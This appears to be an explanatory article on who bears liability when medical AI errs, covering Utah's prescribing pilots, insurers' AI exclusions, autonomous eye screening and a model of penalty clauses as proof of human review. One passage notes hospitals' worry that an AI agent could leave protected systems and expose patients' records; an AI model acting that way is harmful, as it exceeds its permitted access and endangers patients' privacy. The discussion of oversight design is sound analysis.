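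Utah has since dealt with the problem by contract. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and prescribes creams for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that Nolla's user terms "shall not disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's outputs. Nolla also had to submit those terms for review before launch. The agreement Doctronic signed a year earlier preserved patients' legal remedies but did not restrict the company's user terms.

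### How insurers treat AI

Malpractice insurance covers clinicians and hospitals for negligent care. A manufacturer typically relies on general liability insurance for injuries its products cause, and on errors-and-omissions insurance for losses from faulty work. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through both types of manufacturer policy, and that most policyholders haven't checked their cover. These exclusions may therefore affect manufacturers more than radiologists. An indemnity from a young company with no cover for AI claims could be worth little to a hospital.

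Bauer dates a round of insurance exclusions for generative AI to January 2026. Such an exclusion might not apply to software that only sorts scans into "bleed" and "no bleed", but it could apply to a language model that drafts the radiologist's report. By July, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI more widely (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

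Many insurance policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which this omission could lead to disputed claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports an October warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His concern is fair, though he has a commercial reason to prefer narrower exclusions because brokers earn their living by placing cover.

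Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording. The phrase "arising out of" is common in insurance policies, and American courts often read it to require only a loose causal connection. Suppose a radiologist's malpractice policy excluded claims arising out of AI. After missing a bleed, the radiologist would want to argue in court that the AI had misled them, but tell the insurer that the mistake was entirely their own. Blaming the radiologist, by contrast, would help the manufacturer in court and might also help it persuade its own insurer that the AI did not cause the claim.

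Insurers have little claims history to work from. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because no one has asked them to decide. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* that the insurer Beazley surveyed digital health executives and found a gap between what they fear and what drives claims. Insurers that exclude AI may be responding more to uncertainty than to losses.

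Without a claims history, an insurer could ask the questions that Mello and Guha propose for hospitals: how likely the tool is to make an error, how likely someone is to catch it, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how likely the injury is to lead to compensation. An error by a head-scan AI could do serious harm, because an untreated bleed can kill within hours. Radiologists are more likely to catch the error if they have time to read every scan, so an insurer might reasonably make cover conditional on the hospital's reading times. An error in prescribing acne cream would do much less harm, even if nobody checked the prescription.

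### Diabetic-eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another screening in 12 months, or gives no result if the photographs are too poor to analyse.

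Digital Diagnostics, the software's maker, has said that it accepts liability for the diagnosis when a clinic uses the software as directed, and that it carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous AI should do this. This is consistent with the view that whoever controls a decision should be liable for it, since no doctor at the clinic reads the images and so none can override a wrong result.

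A company's acceptance of liability covers less than it may seem to. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the software missed about 13% of patients with more than mild disease. Unless the company's terms promise more, a patient whose disease was missed would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The commitment also depends on the clinic using the software as directed, so the parties could dispute who took a blurred photograph. A hospital that wants to rely on the commitment should therefore get it written into the contract, including how it applies to missed disease and blurred photographs.

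The risk is also easier to accept than it would be for head scans. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so the next screening may catch a case that the first one missed. The company's willingness to accept liability is good evidence that autonomous screening can be insured, but weak evidence that a manufacturer would accept the same liability for a system that sends patients with head injuries home.

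### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity and old prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and passes complicated cases to a physician. The company has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself and, the company says, holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that if patients have problems, "we will take the risk".

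That statement is hard to reconcile with terms of service that disclaim liability. An insurance policy cannot set the standard of care. It pays what its holder owes under the law, up to its limits, and a court would still have to decide whether to judge the AI as a doctor, as a product, or by the conduct of the company that runs it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that, before enrolling any patients, companies in its pilots must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, so patients with claims depend on it staying solvent.

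Doctronic's pilot began with physicians approving each renewal before it reached the pharmacy, which the original agreement required for the first 250 patients. The state later tightened the rule to require 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. After that, the agreement provides for physicians to review the next 1,000 patients' renewals retrospectively and then 5–10% of renewals each month.

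Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians reviewed every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither physician would approve on the information the AI had gathered. Those 22 would go to the pharmacy once physicians review renewals afterwards instead of beforehand.

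Wanting more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have harmed anyone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic analyzed cases where its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk", but the sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own physicians. Its better-known figure, that its AI matches clinicians 99.2% of the time, comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not from renewals.

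Mello considers most of the drugs low risk, but the list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and a missed interaction with it could cause serious bleeding. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the program's immediate suspension. The state instead set up a working group with the board.

### The physician whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in Utah's pilots is issued under a human physician's licence, including those that no physician has reviewed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this ensures that a practitioner is accountable for each order. It could equally make the physician what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a decision they had no opportunity to change.

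Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division will not take action against a provider for relying on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as the provider doesn't deal directly with the patient or another clinician. The office's public answers nevertheless say the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The waiver covers only state discipline, so a patient could still sue the named physician for malpractice. The physician might argue that they never treated the patient, but having let the company prescribe in their name would make that argument harder.

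### Who is liable as Nolla's review decreases

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI starts new treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The right-hand column of the table shows how the ordinary rules of liability would apply to each stage, though no court has yet applied them.

| Stage | What the physician does | Who is likely to be liable for a negligent or defective prescription |
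|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | The approving physician, and Nolla |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | Mainly Nolla; the reviewer if a competent review would have prevented further harm |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Mainly Nolla; the named prescriber's liability is uncertain |

In the first stage, Nolla can make the usual override argument, though it may also have to answer for the physicians who work for it. In the second stage, a patient may have used the cream for days before anyone reviews the decision. The reviewer can tell the patient to stop but can't prevent the first reaction. By the third stage, no physician will have seen most of the prescriptions, so Nolla can make the override argument only for those in the sample.

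The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter safeguards for pilots like Nolla's. It says two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing, such as pregnancy. The last stage involves monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. Whether an AI meets the 95% threshold can depend on how the company counts agreement. Doctronic's result would be 91%, and miss the threshold, if the first physician's view counted, but 97%, and meet it, if either physician's approval were enough.

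Sampling works better for finding patterns of error than for protecting individual patients. If an AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a random 10% sample would contain one of the errors on average, but would have about a 35% chance of containing none. The pilots therefore also have a fail-safe that immediately returns the system to full human review after a severe adverse event or critical failure. This protects later patients, but a patient who has already been injured still needs someone to sue.

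A company could accept liability for Nolla's task more easily than for most other medical tasks. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams, to adults whose acne is not severe, and it must turn away pregnant patients. In Utah's pilots, manufacturers take on liability as human review is removed, but partly because the state made this a condition of entry, and only for treatments where large claims are unlikely.

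### The dispute over agents

Hospitals are considering AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks without approval for each step. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describes a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). They disagree over who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals also worry that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

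Anderson says that in most states the provider is the liable party if something goes wrong with an AI tool. Patients do usually sue the provider, but the claim is too simple as a statement of law, because *Lowe* shows that a software company can face a claim over the same injury. Anderson's account is probably a better description of contract negotiations between hospitals and AI companies. If patients will sue the hospital first, the hospital needs an indemnity, but the AI company has little reason to offer one for actions that depend on how the hospital sets up the agent.

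An override does less to settle this dispute than it does for the head scan. Suppose an agent reads the "no bleed" result, drafts the discharge letter, cancels the follow-up scan and frees the bed. A doctor who approves only the letter hasn't reviewed the cancellation. The hospital can limit which records the agent may change, while the AI company controls how the model behaves within those limits. A contract could divide liability the same way, but after an injury the hospital and the company would still have to work out from the logs whether the permissions or the model had failed.

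The American Medical Association wants those able to prevent harm to be accountable for it, which would support such a division. Anderson sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will come to share liability for semi-autonomous systems. This is one person's account of private negotiations and doesn't include the terms either side has offered.

### Penalty clauses as proof of oversight

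A hospital that buys AI readings with a human check from an outside company can't easily tell whether the check is real. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer asks whether a contract could prove that it is. The company would promise to pay its client a large agreed sum if its work failed. A company that had let its reviewers' skills decay would expect to pay more often, so only one with effective oversight could afford the promise. However, courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above the client's loss, calling it a penalty.

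The company must promise to pay more than the loss because the client can't prove every failure. The client may ordinarily be able to prove a share *p* of failures, but a share *s* of errors escapes detection if the checker relies on the same underlying model as the AI. The company must then promise at least 1/[*p*(1 − *s*)] times the loss. Bauer sets *p* at 78% for a remote radiology reading. If *s* is 40%, the client can prove 47% of failures, and the company must promise about 2.1 times the loss. The promise is credible only if the company can afford it and a court would enforce it.

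American contract law generally ties agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss, so Bauer sets the enforceable multiple of that estimate at 1. English courts have allowed more since *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), provided the sum isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer uses 4 as the English maximum, based on a dispute over default interest on a loan.

The model's central assumption is that an English court would enforce the full multiple of 4 if it recognised human oversight as a legitimate interest, and would otherwise award only the loss. The court would recognise that interest only if a clause could prove oversight at the multiple people expect courts to enforce, so its decision would depend partly on people's expectations about the law.

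If companies and their clients expect a multiple of 2, the clause works in about 46% of cases in the model. Courts enforce a multiple of 4 in those cases and 1 in the other 54%, for an average of 2.38. Once people expect 2.38, the clause works in more cases, and the average keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they start by expecting 1.6, the average falls to 1.23 and then to 1. The dividing line between these two outcomes is a starting expectation of 1.77. At a multiple of 1, a clause can prove oversight only if clients can prove every failure.

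Insurance matters because a company can't credibly promise more than it can pay. If insurance exclusions left English companies able to pay only 1.5 times the loss, the expected multiple would fall below the dividing line in the model's third period. The multiple would not recover even if the insurance were restored after that, although an exclusion lasting one period would do no permanent damage. When Bauer adds random shifts in expectations, recovery becomes possible but can take an extremely long time.

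A computer has checked part of the mathematics, so that part of the reasoning is reliable, but the check doesn't test the assumptions. Bauer calibrated the figures instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest in oversight. The assumption about when courts would recognise it is also questionable, because a judge could easily accept that a hospital has a legitimate interest in real human review even if penalty clauses were a poor way to prove it. The collapse might then never happen. Bauer also accepts that the parties could limit the damage by redrafting the payment as part of the main bargain, to which the English rule on penalties doesn't apply.

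The model measures the loss by the value of the contract between the two businesses. In Bauer's English results, the penalty clause for a single radiology reading still works after the exclusions because the reading is worth so little compared with a company's capital. But the brain damage from a missed bleed could cost thousands of times more than the reading. An injured patient isn't a party to the clause and would still have to sue under the ordinary rules.
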